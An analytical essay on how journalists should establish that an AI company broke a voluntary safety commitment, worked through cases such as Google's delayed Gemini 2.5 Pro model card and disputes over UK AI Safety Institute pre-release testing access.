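# Evidentiary standards for reporting that an AI lab broke a safety commitment

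## What a report of a broken safety commitment has to show

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety commitments, including promises to test models before release, publish the results and hold back systems whose risks they cannot contain. Most of these commitments are voluntary. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the White House, which obtained the first large set, created no mechanism for monitoring them. Academics, campaigners and journalists have done most of the checking, and news organisations have reported many times that a company broke a commitment.

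In one such story, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Fortune, April 9, 2025), Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a system card or model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and risks. In the rest of the headline, Fortune called this an "apparent violation of promises" made to the US government and at international summits.

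Fortune was right about a violation only if four things were true. Google had to have made a promise (existence). The promise had to cover this model and the publication of a report about it (scope). Google had to have failed to publish the report (non-performance). And no revision of the promise, exception within it or later deadline could have excused the failure (lack of excuse). Every breach requires all four, because a breach means doing what a commitment in force ruled out, or not doing what it required.

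### The four parts, and what would refute each

A commitment exists if the company bound itself to do or not do something before the conduct in question. Nolan and Kahn could easily show this by citing three texts that Google had accepted: a set of commitments to the White House in July 2023, a code of conduct from the G7 group of governments that October, and a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The copy of the Seoul text kept by AGORA, a policy archive, lists Google as a signatory (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). There would be no commitment if the company had not signed, if the speaker had no authority to bind it, or if the supposed promise came from a journalist's paraphrase that was firmer than the original words.

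A report also has to show that the commitment was made before the conduct that allegedly broke it. Both TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, placed the Seoul summit in February 2024, but the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is dated May 21. The error didn't affect the allegation, because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If Google had released the model in April 2024, the release would have come before the commitment and the allegation would have been wrong.

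Whether a commitment covers a release depends on the commitment's own definitions. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly" qualified, and Google's claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" supports that judgment. A company can refute this part of a report by showing that the model, or the kind of release, falls outside the definitions. OpenAI made this argument in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Nolan reports that the company described the model as "not a frontier model". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, similarly explained Google's missing report by saying that the release was "experimental".

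Readers tend to mistake evidence that a lab did not do what it promised for the whole case. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that failure was close to certain, because model cards are public and a Google spokesperson had told Fortune that the card was "forthcoming", conceding that it was not yet out. A link to a card with an earlier date would have refuted the claim. Failure is harder to show when the promise concerns conduct inside a company. Outsiders cannot see how a developer guards its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so finding no sign of a promised safeguard is only weak evidence that it does not exist.

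A report also has to address possible excuses. The word "forthcoming" was one, since it implies that the deadline had not passed, and the White House text requires companies to publish reports but sets no date. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, under which the signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul text has an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

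A reporter can't rule out every possible excuse, but can read the whole commitment, compare archived versions of it, look for later statements about it and ask the company to respond to the allegation before publication (the right of reply). A company with a good excuse has good reason to give it then. Later statements can also rule out an excuse. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, OpenAI wrote that it "remains committed" to what it had promised at the earlier summits, so it could hardly argue that those promises had already lapsed by then.

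### The promises that companies are measured against

Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made the White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more signed later. The eight commitments include testing by outside experts and public reporting on new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) says that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together on safety tests at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at Seoul in May 2024, go further. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds set in advance.

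A safety framework is a company's own protocol for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Companies began to publish them in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy and notes that four more companies had joined the original sixteen in agreeing to write one. Each company writes its own framework, so it can also revise it.

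Journalists hold companies to less formal statements as well. In a July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling future superintelligent systems. Executives' remarks can contain promises too. When Doshi defended the "experimental" release, she added that Google would publish a model card once the model launched in production. Such a remark can be specific, but it may be unclear whether the speaker was committing the company to something or describing its plans.

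California has since made some of these duties legally binding through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The Act places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

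The statute makes several parts of the claim easier for a reporter to establish. The reporter does not have to prove that the company agreed to anything, the report has a due date, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the accusation is also more serious, because a court may one day decide whether the company broke the law.

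### Why four likely parts can make a doubtful whole

Suppose an editor looks at a draft story and finds each part of it convincing. The claim as a whole can still be shaky, because it fails if any one part fails. The chain rule of probability gives the size of the effect. Write E for existence, S for scope, N for non-performance and X for the lack of an excuse, and read the vertical bar as "given":

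P(E, S, N and X) = P(E) × P(S | E) × P(N | E, S) × P(X | E, S, N)

As an illustration, suppose existence has a probability of 0.95, scope 0.8, non-performance 0.9 and lack of excuse 0.9, each given the ones before it. The product is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.62. Each part is likely, but a newspaper that printed ten such stories as fact should expect about four to be wrong. For the whole claim to reach 0.95, four equally strong parts would each need a probability of nearly 0.99.

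By the same arithmetic, a reporter in this example would gain more from a day studying the definitions than from a day looking for another copy of the promise. Removing all doubt that the promise exists raises the total only from 0.62 to 0.65, while removing all doubt about its scope raises it to 0.77.

Each part has to be judged given the ones before it, because the parts are not independent. Suppose a company promised to publish a report and had not done so by the end of release day. If the promise meant publication that day, the company certainly failed to perform. If it meant publication within a reasonable time, the missing report is much weaker evidence of non-performance. An editor who judges non-performance on the strict reading and lack of excuse on the lenient one will get a combined probability that is not valid for either reading.

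Citing several promises, as Nolan and Kahn did, strengthens a report less if one defense could answer them all. If there were a 0.62 chance that the company broke each of three promises, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 0.94. But all three promises concerned the same release and the same missing document, so a good answer on one, such as a convincing case that the release was only a trial, might well answer the others. If the three were completely dependent, the chance would stay at 0.62. A headline alleging that the company broke promises made both to the US government and at summits is true only if there were at least two breaches, which is harder to establish than one.

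### Verdicts other than "broken"

When a part fails, it often fails in a way that supports some other finding about the company. Six verdicts cover most cases:

- Broken: all four parts hold. The Seoul signatories gave themselves a date for publishing a framework, so an original signatory that had published none when the French summit closed in February 2025 had broken that clause.
- Kept late: the company did what it had promised, but after the due date. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after the release, by TIME's count, and OpenAI took the same 22 days over the safety report for its Deep Research tool. Calling either one late assumes a reading on which the report was due at release.
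- Partly kept: the company did some of what it promised. Google's first card had only a brief section on safety tests. A longer version followed on April 28 and mentioned outside testers without naming them.
- Revised: the company changed the text. Google removed several limits on the uses of AI from its AI Principles in February 2025, a change that drew a protest in Senator Markey's office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025). A revision that comes before the conduct prevents a breach, whatever one thinks of it. A revision that comes afterwards does not undo one.
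- Not yet due: the time for performance has not run out. OpenAI's 20% promise covered four years from July 2023, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported after ten months that the company had never delivered. The company had by then disbanded the team that was to use the computing power, which makes the plea of "not yet" harder to sustain.
- Unproven: the evidence does not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators drawn from the White House commitments, and the average score was 54%. A zero on an indicator meant that they had found no sufficient public documentation from the company. As they acknowledge, a company might have kept its promise and published nothing about it.

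Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but it would be a mistake to report that they had left their weights unprotected. A company may have decent reasons not to disclose its security measures.

A verdict also applies only to one clause at one time. On April 9, it was accurate to write that Google's report was missing. Once the card appeared on April 16, the most anyone could claim about the card itself was that it was late. The same release can also earn different verdicts under different clauses. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* is more careful about this in its text than in its title. It accuses Google of violating only "the spirit of" the Seoul clause on assessing risks before deployment, and uses the word "explicitly" only for the clause on explaining the role of outside parties such as governments.

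### How much a headline's verb claims

"Broke", "violated" and "reneged" are the strongest words. A publication that uses one without attribution is itself asserting all four parts. PauseAI does this in its title, and Nolan and Kahn do it in their Fortune story when they write that Google's failure to publish "reneges on previous commitments".

"Apparent violation" is weaker. It suits a case in which the promise and the absence of the document are both clear, but the promise's scope or a possible excuse is still in question. That was roughly the position on April 9. The Fortune story's wording is inconsistent. It uses "apparent violation" in the headline, attributes the charge to critics in the opening sentence, uses "reneges" without a hedge two paragraphs later, and further down describes Google as "potentially in violation" of the Seoul clause on outside parties. The last phrase needs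 its own hedge because it concerns a separate promise, but the first three wordings all describe the same missing report on the same evidence.

A report that a lab was "accused of" breaking a commitment claims only that someone made the accusation. When 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, Nolan's headline stated that lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The headline was true because the letter existed, and it would have been true even if the lawmakers were mistaken. To show whether the charge holds, the body of such a story has to set the text of the promise beside the facts and the company's denial. Hedges of this kind are also quickly dropped. The regulatory news service MLex used "accused" in its headline, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, but its summary began by stating flatly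 that the company "has failed to honor" the commitments.

"Sources say" attributes a claim to people who are supposed to know the facts first-hand. Kahn's headline on the 20% promise ends with those words, and the article relied on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Readers can learn from the phrase where the information came from, but not how many people knew a particular detail or whether they learned it separately. Such testimony mostly helps establish whether the lab did what it promised, because insiders can report how much computing power a team received. Outsiders can judge what a promise to the public meant by reading its text.

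Some headlines contain two hedges. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, attributed even the "may have" to a watchdog group, the Midas Project. Taken literally, such a headline is false only if the watchdog never raised the possibility. The caution is reasonable when no court has ruled, but readers learn almost nothing from it about how strong the case is.

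Some verbs, such as "retreat", allege no breach. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 on a review for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. "Retreat" is a fair word for that, but "broke" would have required a case in which a company reached a threshold, continued development and changed the commitment only afterwards.

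## Whether the company made the promise at all

Reporters who write that an AI company made a promise rely on five main kinds of evidence. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A text the company signed or published | The company accepted these words on this date | The words may express only a hope |
| An executive's recorded statement | The executive said this | The executive may have been describing a plan, or may have lacked the authority to bind the company |
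| A government's announcement on the company's behalf | Officials wanted the public to believe that the company had agreed | Officials may have overstated a vague agreement |
| A private assurance that others recall | Someone came away with this impression | Memories shift, and there is no wording to check |
| Common belief | Many people repeat the claim | They may all have it from one source |

This order has exceptions. A clear promise in a recorded interview is better evidence than a signed text full of aspirations, and a government's announcement carries more weight if the company negotiated the wording. In general, evidence is stronger the closer it is to words the company chose.

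The ranking matters most in a dispute about the UK AISI, the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In April 2024, Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal* that several leading labs had not given the institute access to their models before release. Many readers concluded that the labs had broken a promise made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

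### Three official accounts of one agreement

The British government published three accounts of the agreement on November 2, 2023, the last day of the summit. The Chair's statement on safety testing sets out the plan itself, and its wording is the weakest of the three. The governments and companies recognized the importance of joint tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. They also acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. But no company undertakes in the statement to give a model to anyone. The statement gives each government a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. It does not make the UK AISI the tester of American models.

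The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is firmer. It records that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and that the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The UK also "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute to allow pre-deployment testing. That last passage is evidence against any denial that there was a promise, because it specifies who promised, to whom, and when the testing would happen. The summary's weakness is that it reports the commitments without quoting them. For details of the testing plan, it refers readers to the Chair's statement, which contains no such commitments.

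The prime minister was the most emphatic. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He said the partnership rested on "a series of principles" about shared responsibilities, which is a fair description of the Chair's statement. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK had to their models. A company could keep that promise without giving access before release, by giving officials better tools for studying models already on sale.

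The executives the government quoted that day promised much less. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he was excited to see the institute launch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither mentioned handing over unreleased models.

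A reporter who found the same claim in all three official accounts would still have only one source, because all three came from the host government, which had a strong incentive to present the summit as a success. The accounts may still be accurate, since the companies could have said more in the room than the Chair's statement records. Some journalists immediately noticed gaps in the accounts. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, and TIME reported that Sunak had not explained how, if at all, the agreement differed from an announcement he had made in June.

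### The earlier promise of "early or priority access"

The June announcement is better evidence of a promise than anything from Bletchley. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak met Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI at Downing Street in May 2023 and got each of them to agree to give his government prerelease access to their latest models. TIME cites two people with knowledge of the meeting for another detail of the conversation, but gives no source for the agreement. In June, Sunak told a technology conference that the three labs had committed to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes.

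TIME adds that the government had negotiated this wording with the labs. If so, the wording is close to the companies' own, even though a politician read it out. A reporter could defend saying that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the British government some kind of special access.

It is less clear that the labs promised access before release. Sunak announced "early or priority" access, so a lab that let British testers in first on launch day could argue that it had given them priority. TIME's paraphrase, "prerelease access", is firmer than Sunak's wording. The labs and the government had also not agreed on what access meant. Officials asked for the model weights, the labs refused, and the government dropped the request once it became clear that a chat interface would be enough for its tests.

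Meta was not one of the three labs, so a claim that it broke a promise to the UK AISI has to rest on the Bletchley announcement alone. A claim about OpenAI or Anthropic can draw on both announcements. Reporters who treated "the labs" as a single group missed this difference.

### How the announcement became common belief

Over the next six months, officials and journalists described the Bletchley agreement in increasingly definite terms. A week after the summit, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for technology, told the House of Commons that the government had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models". In the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Matt Rodda of the opposition Labour Party pointed out that all the commitments were voluntary and asked whether anything would stop a company that no longer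 wanted to cooperate. Donelan answered that the agreement was "monumental" and the start of a process, but she did not name any mechanism that would stop such a company.

In early 2024 Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", according to China Daily. His careful wording leaves open whether the companies agreed to supply models by a particular date. But the same article described the companies as having "signed voluntary commitments" to subject their software to the institute's tests. The Chair's statement lists participants but has no signatures.

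Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, gave members of Parliament a stronger version. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quotes him as saying that nine developers had agreed to work with governments "to do pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks". Clifford was well placed to know what the companies had said, so his account is worth more than a journalist's summary. But he had represented the government that was claiming the success, and his words do not appear in the Chair's statement, which the committee cites in a footnote to them. Even the number of companies is uncertain. The committee counts nine but names ten, including both Google and Google DeepMind. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists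 nine, omitting xAI, and calls them "signatories", although there was no signed document that could settle the count.

The committee hedged in its recommendations, writing that if any developer had refused access, this would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. Its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), omitted the word "reported" and quoted the committee's chair, Greg Clark, as saying the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". Computer Weekly then wrote in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* that the firms had agreed to this voluntarily. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, likewise lists an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing" among the summit's results in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble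 paid off*.

A reporter who searched for the promise in mid-2024 would have found it reported in a parliamentary report, the trade press, a law firm's news page and a think tank's analysis. None of these adds much to what a handful of British officials had said. They show that many people believed the companies had made the promise, which is relevant to whether the companies should have corrected that belief, but they are poor evidence that the companies had made it.

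### The dispute of spring 2024

Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta, which were about to release new models, had not given the UK AISI access for pre-release testing. Politico also reported that Anthropic had not yet allowed such tests and that only Google DeepMind had given access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

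Politico had a respectable number of sources, four, for non-performance, but its readers still depended on Sunak and his government for evidence of the promise itself. Its headline reflected this fairly well by attributing the "landmark" deal to Sunak and saying that he was struggling to implement it.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, went further. It told its newsletter readers that the commitments had apparently "fallen through", and took this as "a strong signal" that people should not trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Skeptics on online forums then looked for the commitment and could not find it. One of them eventually found the Chair's statement, which none of the news stories they had seen linked to, and observed that no company in it affirmatively commits to submitting future models to the UK AISI. A commenter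 under the newsletter suspected a "game-of-telephone", in which each writer had slightly strengthened the previous writer's claim.

The skeptics read the Chair's statement correctly, but journalists did not invent the promise. The Chair's summary mentions "commitments from companies" to allow pre-deployment testing. The British government said that the companies had made the promise, although the companies had not published it in their own words.

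In response, the newsletter's writer reworded the opening to describe the evidence more clearly. It now begins with Sunak's announcement and quotes him on working together to test models before release. This helps readers see where the claim came from, but the wording is still not quite accurate, because the newsletter introduces the quotation with "committed" while Sunak spoke of an "agreement". The writer also left the conclusion about trusting companies unchanged, although it depends on the promise being real. A commenter in the same thread gave a more defensible verdict, which was that there was probably some verbal or handshake agreement and the labs broke its spirit, but that it would be incorrect to say they had violated specific written commitments.

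A participant in one of the forum discussions also challenged the other half of Politico's story. The participant reported hearing privately, from people at the UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models before release. This is second-hand testimony from anonymous people, and the participant could not give details. It deserves little weight on its own, but it would be a good reason for a journalist to make more calls.

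Later evidence fits Politico's account better but doesn't settle the question. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) mentions tests on one frontier model before its deployment and "real engagement" from leading companies on further pre-deployment testing. In January 2025, TIME named three models that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Only Gemini Ultra had come out when Politico's article appeared. However, TIME wrote "at least three", so there may have been others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, so preparations to share it may already have been under way in April. Politico and the people who called its article wrong could each have been partly right.

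On this evidence, a reporter in April 2024 could have written that Sunak had announced an agreement on testing models before release, and that four people said OpenAI and Meta had not given his institute access to their next models. The reporter could also have written that OpenAI and Anthropic, though not Meta, had earlier accepted a commitment to give "early or priority access". The available evidence did not support the headline "Labs break promise to UK".

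### Whether silence confirms a promise

Defenders of the broken-promise story also pointed out that when journalists asked the labs about access, no lab replied that it had never promised any. If the promise was a misunderstanding, they argued, the obvious answer would have been to deny making it.

How strongly a company's silence suggests that it made a promise depends on how likely it would be to stay silent if it had made none. Suppose a reporter starts out thinking that a promise is as likely as not, and that a company that made one would let the claim pass without denying it 95% of the time. If a company that made no promise would stay silent only 10% of the time, silence raises the probability of a promise from 50% to about 90%. If it would stay silent 60% of the time, silence raises the probability only to about 61%.

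The higher figure seems closer to the truth, because the labs had several reasons to keep quiet. A denial would have meant publicly contradicting a prime minister about the main achievement of his summit. Some labs were still negotiating the terms of access with the institute and may have hoped for an agreement that would make the question irrelevant. A company that says "we never promised to let the government test our models" also sounds as if it objects to safety testing. Details about who had shared which unreleased model were commercially secret.

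What the journalists asked also matters. If a company declines to answer "Did you promise this?", that is stronger evidence that it made the promise than if it answers "Why haven't you granted access?" without disputing the premise. Clark's published reply, about how hard testing was, and Clegg's, about jurisdiction, both read like answers to the second question. Either reply could have come from someone who had promised nothing or from someone making excuses for a broken promise. To make silence informative, a reporter should quote the alleged promise to the company, ask whether the company made it, and print the reply or the refusal to answer.

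Even if the labs had promised nothing, they probably knew that officials and the public believed they had. Some forum participants thought this gave the labs a duty to correct the belief. Others replied that nobody can be expected to rebut every rumor, and that a government should not be able to create obligations for a company just by announcing them.

The case for a duty is strongest when other people are acting on the belief and the company benefits. Both conditions arguably held in Britain. In the November debate, Donelan defended the decision not to rush into AI legislation partly by pointing to what the government had achieved without it, including the agreement on pre-deployment testing. A lab that knew this agreement was empty, and let ministers cite it as a reason to wait, would have gained from their mistake. It would also have been well placed to correct them, at least in private.

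A company that fails in its duty to correct officials' false belief that it made a promise has misled people by staying silent. This is a different offense from breaking a promise and needs different evidence. A reporter would have to show that the company knew what officials believed, knew the belief was false, and had a reasonable chance to correct it. The headline "Labs let ministers believe in a testing deal" might be as damaging as "Labs broke a testing deal", but no reporter can support both about the same lab, because the first assumes there was no deal to break.

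### Private assurances about the frontier

Reporters can compare the official texts from the Bletchley summit, but a reported private assurance may have no written record. After Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and presented the largest as better than its rivals on common benchmarks, some people said the company's leaders had previously assured them privately that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

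Anthropic's published statements were weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. It also said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. A listener could easily have taken this for a policy of staying behind the frontier, particularly if an executive expressed similar views in conversation. But a company that describes its wishes and past decisions has not promised to act the same way in future.

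To show that there was a promise, a reporter would need to know who gave the assurance, to whom, when and in roughly what words. A listener might mistake "we don't want to" for "we won't" during the conversation, or confuse the two when recalling it two years later. An email or a note from the time would help a great deal, as would accounts from several people who heard the assurance in separate conversations and had not since compared recollections. Without such details, a story can report that people say they received assurances, but not that Anthropic broke a promise. Even a well-documented assurance to an investor or a prospective employee would be a promise to that person, not to the public, and the story should make this clear.

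### Mythos 5.1: a broken promise or a discontinued practice

Access to the UK AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, came up again in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to a restricted group of partners on September 1. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, writes that the newspaper's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, said the decision had caused concern in the British government and at the institute. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had given no public explanation when these articles appeared.

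There is good evidence that Anthropic had previously cooperated. As Ticong notes, the company said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The institute published an evaluation of an earlier Mythos model in April 2026. It also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had likewise restricted to selected American organisations, so restricted release alone does not explain why the company treated Mythos 5.1 differently.

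None of this proves that Anthropic promised to continue, because describing what it shared in the past does not commit it to sharing in the future. The best candidate for a promise is still the "early or priority access" of June 2023, which had no published end date. To call the Mythos 5.1 decision a breach of it, a reporter would have to argue that those words still applied three years later, covered every major model, and required access before release. The Chair's statement from Bletchley would not help much, because it emphasizes each government's role in evaluating models developed in its own country, and Anthropic reportedly did give American testers access.

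The British government did not allege a broken promise either. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Inferring that Anthropic made no promise would be another argument from silence. Even if the government would have known of a promise, its silence is no stronger as evidence, because the institute depends on the labs' goodwill. TIME reported that officials in 2023 thought it far more important to keep the labs cooperative than to antagonize them.

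The claim that Anthropic ended an unbroken practice needs checking. ITPro describes the decision as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. Yet the Center for AI Safety wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it. The two statements conflict unless ITPro was counting only from when regular testing began. TNW repeats a broader claim from the Financial Times that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. That appears to conflict with *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, in which TIME reported that Google DeepMind had not given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

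Most of the coverage used suitably neutral verbs, such as "withholds" and "keeps". Semafor's headline, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), is less neutral because "skirts" suggests that Anthropic evaded a review it was supposed to undergo. The reports support the narrower claim that Anthropic departed from its recent practice for one model.

A signed agreement could change that verdict. In August 2024, the UK AISI's American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for pre-deployment access, TIME reported. According to the law firm Wiggin, the British government said in its reply to the Commons committee that work was continuing to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after deployment. This suggests that whatever the companies accepted at Bletchley did not settle the terms of access. If Anthropic has since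 signed such an agreement with the British institute, its terms would show whether withholding Mythos 5.1 was a breach, and a reporter should ask both sides for them.

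## What a vaguely worded promise requires

Google does not dispute that it accepted the White House and Seoul commitments. Whether it broke them with Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what they required, and their wording leaves much of that open. A reporter can analyze such a promise by answering five questions: who has to act, what they have to do, for which models, by when, and for whom. If the text doesn't answer a question, the reporter lists the answers a reasonable person might give. Each combination of answers is one reading of the promise, with its own test of whether the company kept it.

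The reporter then checks the company's conduct against each reasonable reading of the promise. If the company broke the promise under every reading, the reporter can say so without qualification. If it broke the promise under only some, the reporter has to specify which, for instance by writing that the company broke its promise if "report" meant "report at release". If it didn't break the promise under any reading, the reporter can't say that it did, even if the company behaved badly.

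A reasonable reading should fit the rest of the document as well as the disputed phrase, and it should leave the promise with some point. A reading under which the company could never break the promise is suspect. What the company could expect its audience to understand also matters, since the public had only the words to go on. The company's own explanation deserves some weight, but less if the company first offered it after someone complained. Courts have their own rules for vague terms, but a news story can be fair without predicting how a judge would rule.

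An editor can give each reading of the promise a rough weight. Suppose half of fair-minded readers would take a promise to report as meaning "at release", 35% as "within a reasonable time" and 15% as "eventually". If the conduct certainly breaches the first reading, has a 40% chance of breaching the second and doesn't breach the third, the weighted total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0, or 0.64. This number mostly measures how far fair-minded readers would agree that there was a breach. It isn't quite the probability of a hidden fact, because although an archived web page can settle whether a report existed on a certain day, no document can reveal a deadline that the signatories never agreed on.

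### Promises too vague to test

Political scientists who study election promises have faced the same problem. In a 1996 study of the Thatcher and Reagan governments, *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States*, Terry Royed counted a statement as a pledge only if an observer could judge objectively whether the promised action or outcome had happened. Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues (2017) used the same idea in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* to compare more than 20,000 pledges from twelve countries. Under this testability criterion, "we will cut income tax" counts as a pledge, but "we will build a fairer society" does not.

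The criterion would exclude much of what AI companies have promised. The White House signatories agreed to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" research on societal risks, and the Seoul signatories promised to develop their models "responsibly" and to "continually invest" in managing risk. None of these phrases has a standard for judging success. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit easily meets the criterion. The promises to report on new models meet it only in part, because anyone can check whether a report exists but the texts set no deadline for it.

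Researchers can usually judge an election pledge at the end of a government's term, even when the manifesto sets no deadline. Companies have no terms of office, so their promises lack this default deadline. OpenAI did set a four-year period for its promise of 20% of its computing power, but did not specify how quickly it would provide that share within the period.

Requiring a promise to be testable makes sense for researchers who have to classify thousands of statements consistently, but it is a little too strict for a reporter looking at one, because a vague promise can still be clearly broken. If a company promised to prioritize research on societal risks and then ended all such research, it would have broken the promise on any reasonable reading, even though nobody could say exactly how much research would have been enough.

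### The words Google accepted

In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports "should include" the safety evaluations the company conducted, covering dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them. They should also include limitations that affect how people should use the model, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of the model's fitness for deployment.

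The Seoul text is less detailed. Its signatories affirmed a list of existing best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains" of suitable and unsuitable use. This repeats the heading of the White House commitment but omits the list of what the reports should include. In paragraph VII, the signatories separately promised "public transparency" about safety assessments, subject to exceptions. In paragraph VIII, as AGORA's copy shows, they undertook to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics are involved in assessing risks.

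Neither text sets a deadline for reports on models, but the White House document contains some evidence about timing. It opens with the principle that companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and it says this duty includes testing them and publishing the results. It also says the reports should help users understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. People start using a model on the day it comes out, so if the report arrives weeks later, the first users lack that information until then.

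Publication at release is the most natural reading of these passages, but not the only reasonable one. The opening principles are the government's summary, not the commitment itself. The Seoul text also sets a deadline for the safety frameworks but not for this publication, and that omission may be deliberate.

### What Google published, and when

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) described it as an experimental version but also as part of "our most intelligent AI model". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days later. The card has eight pages including the cover, although Fortune counted six.

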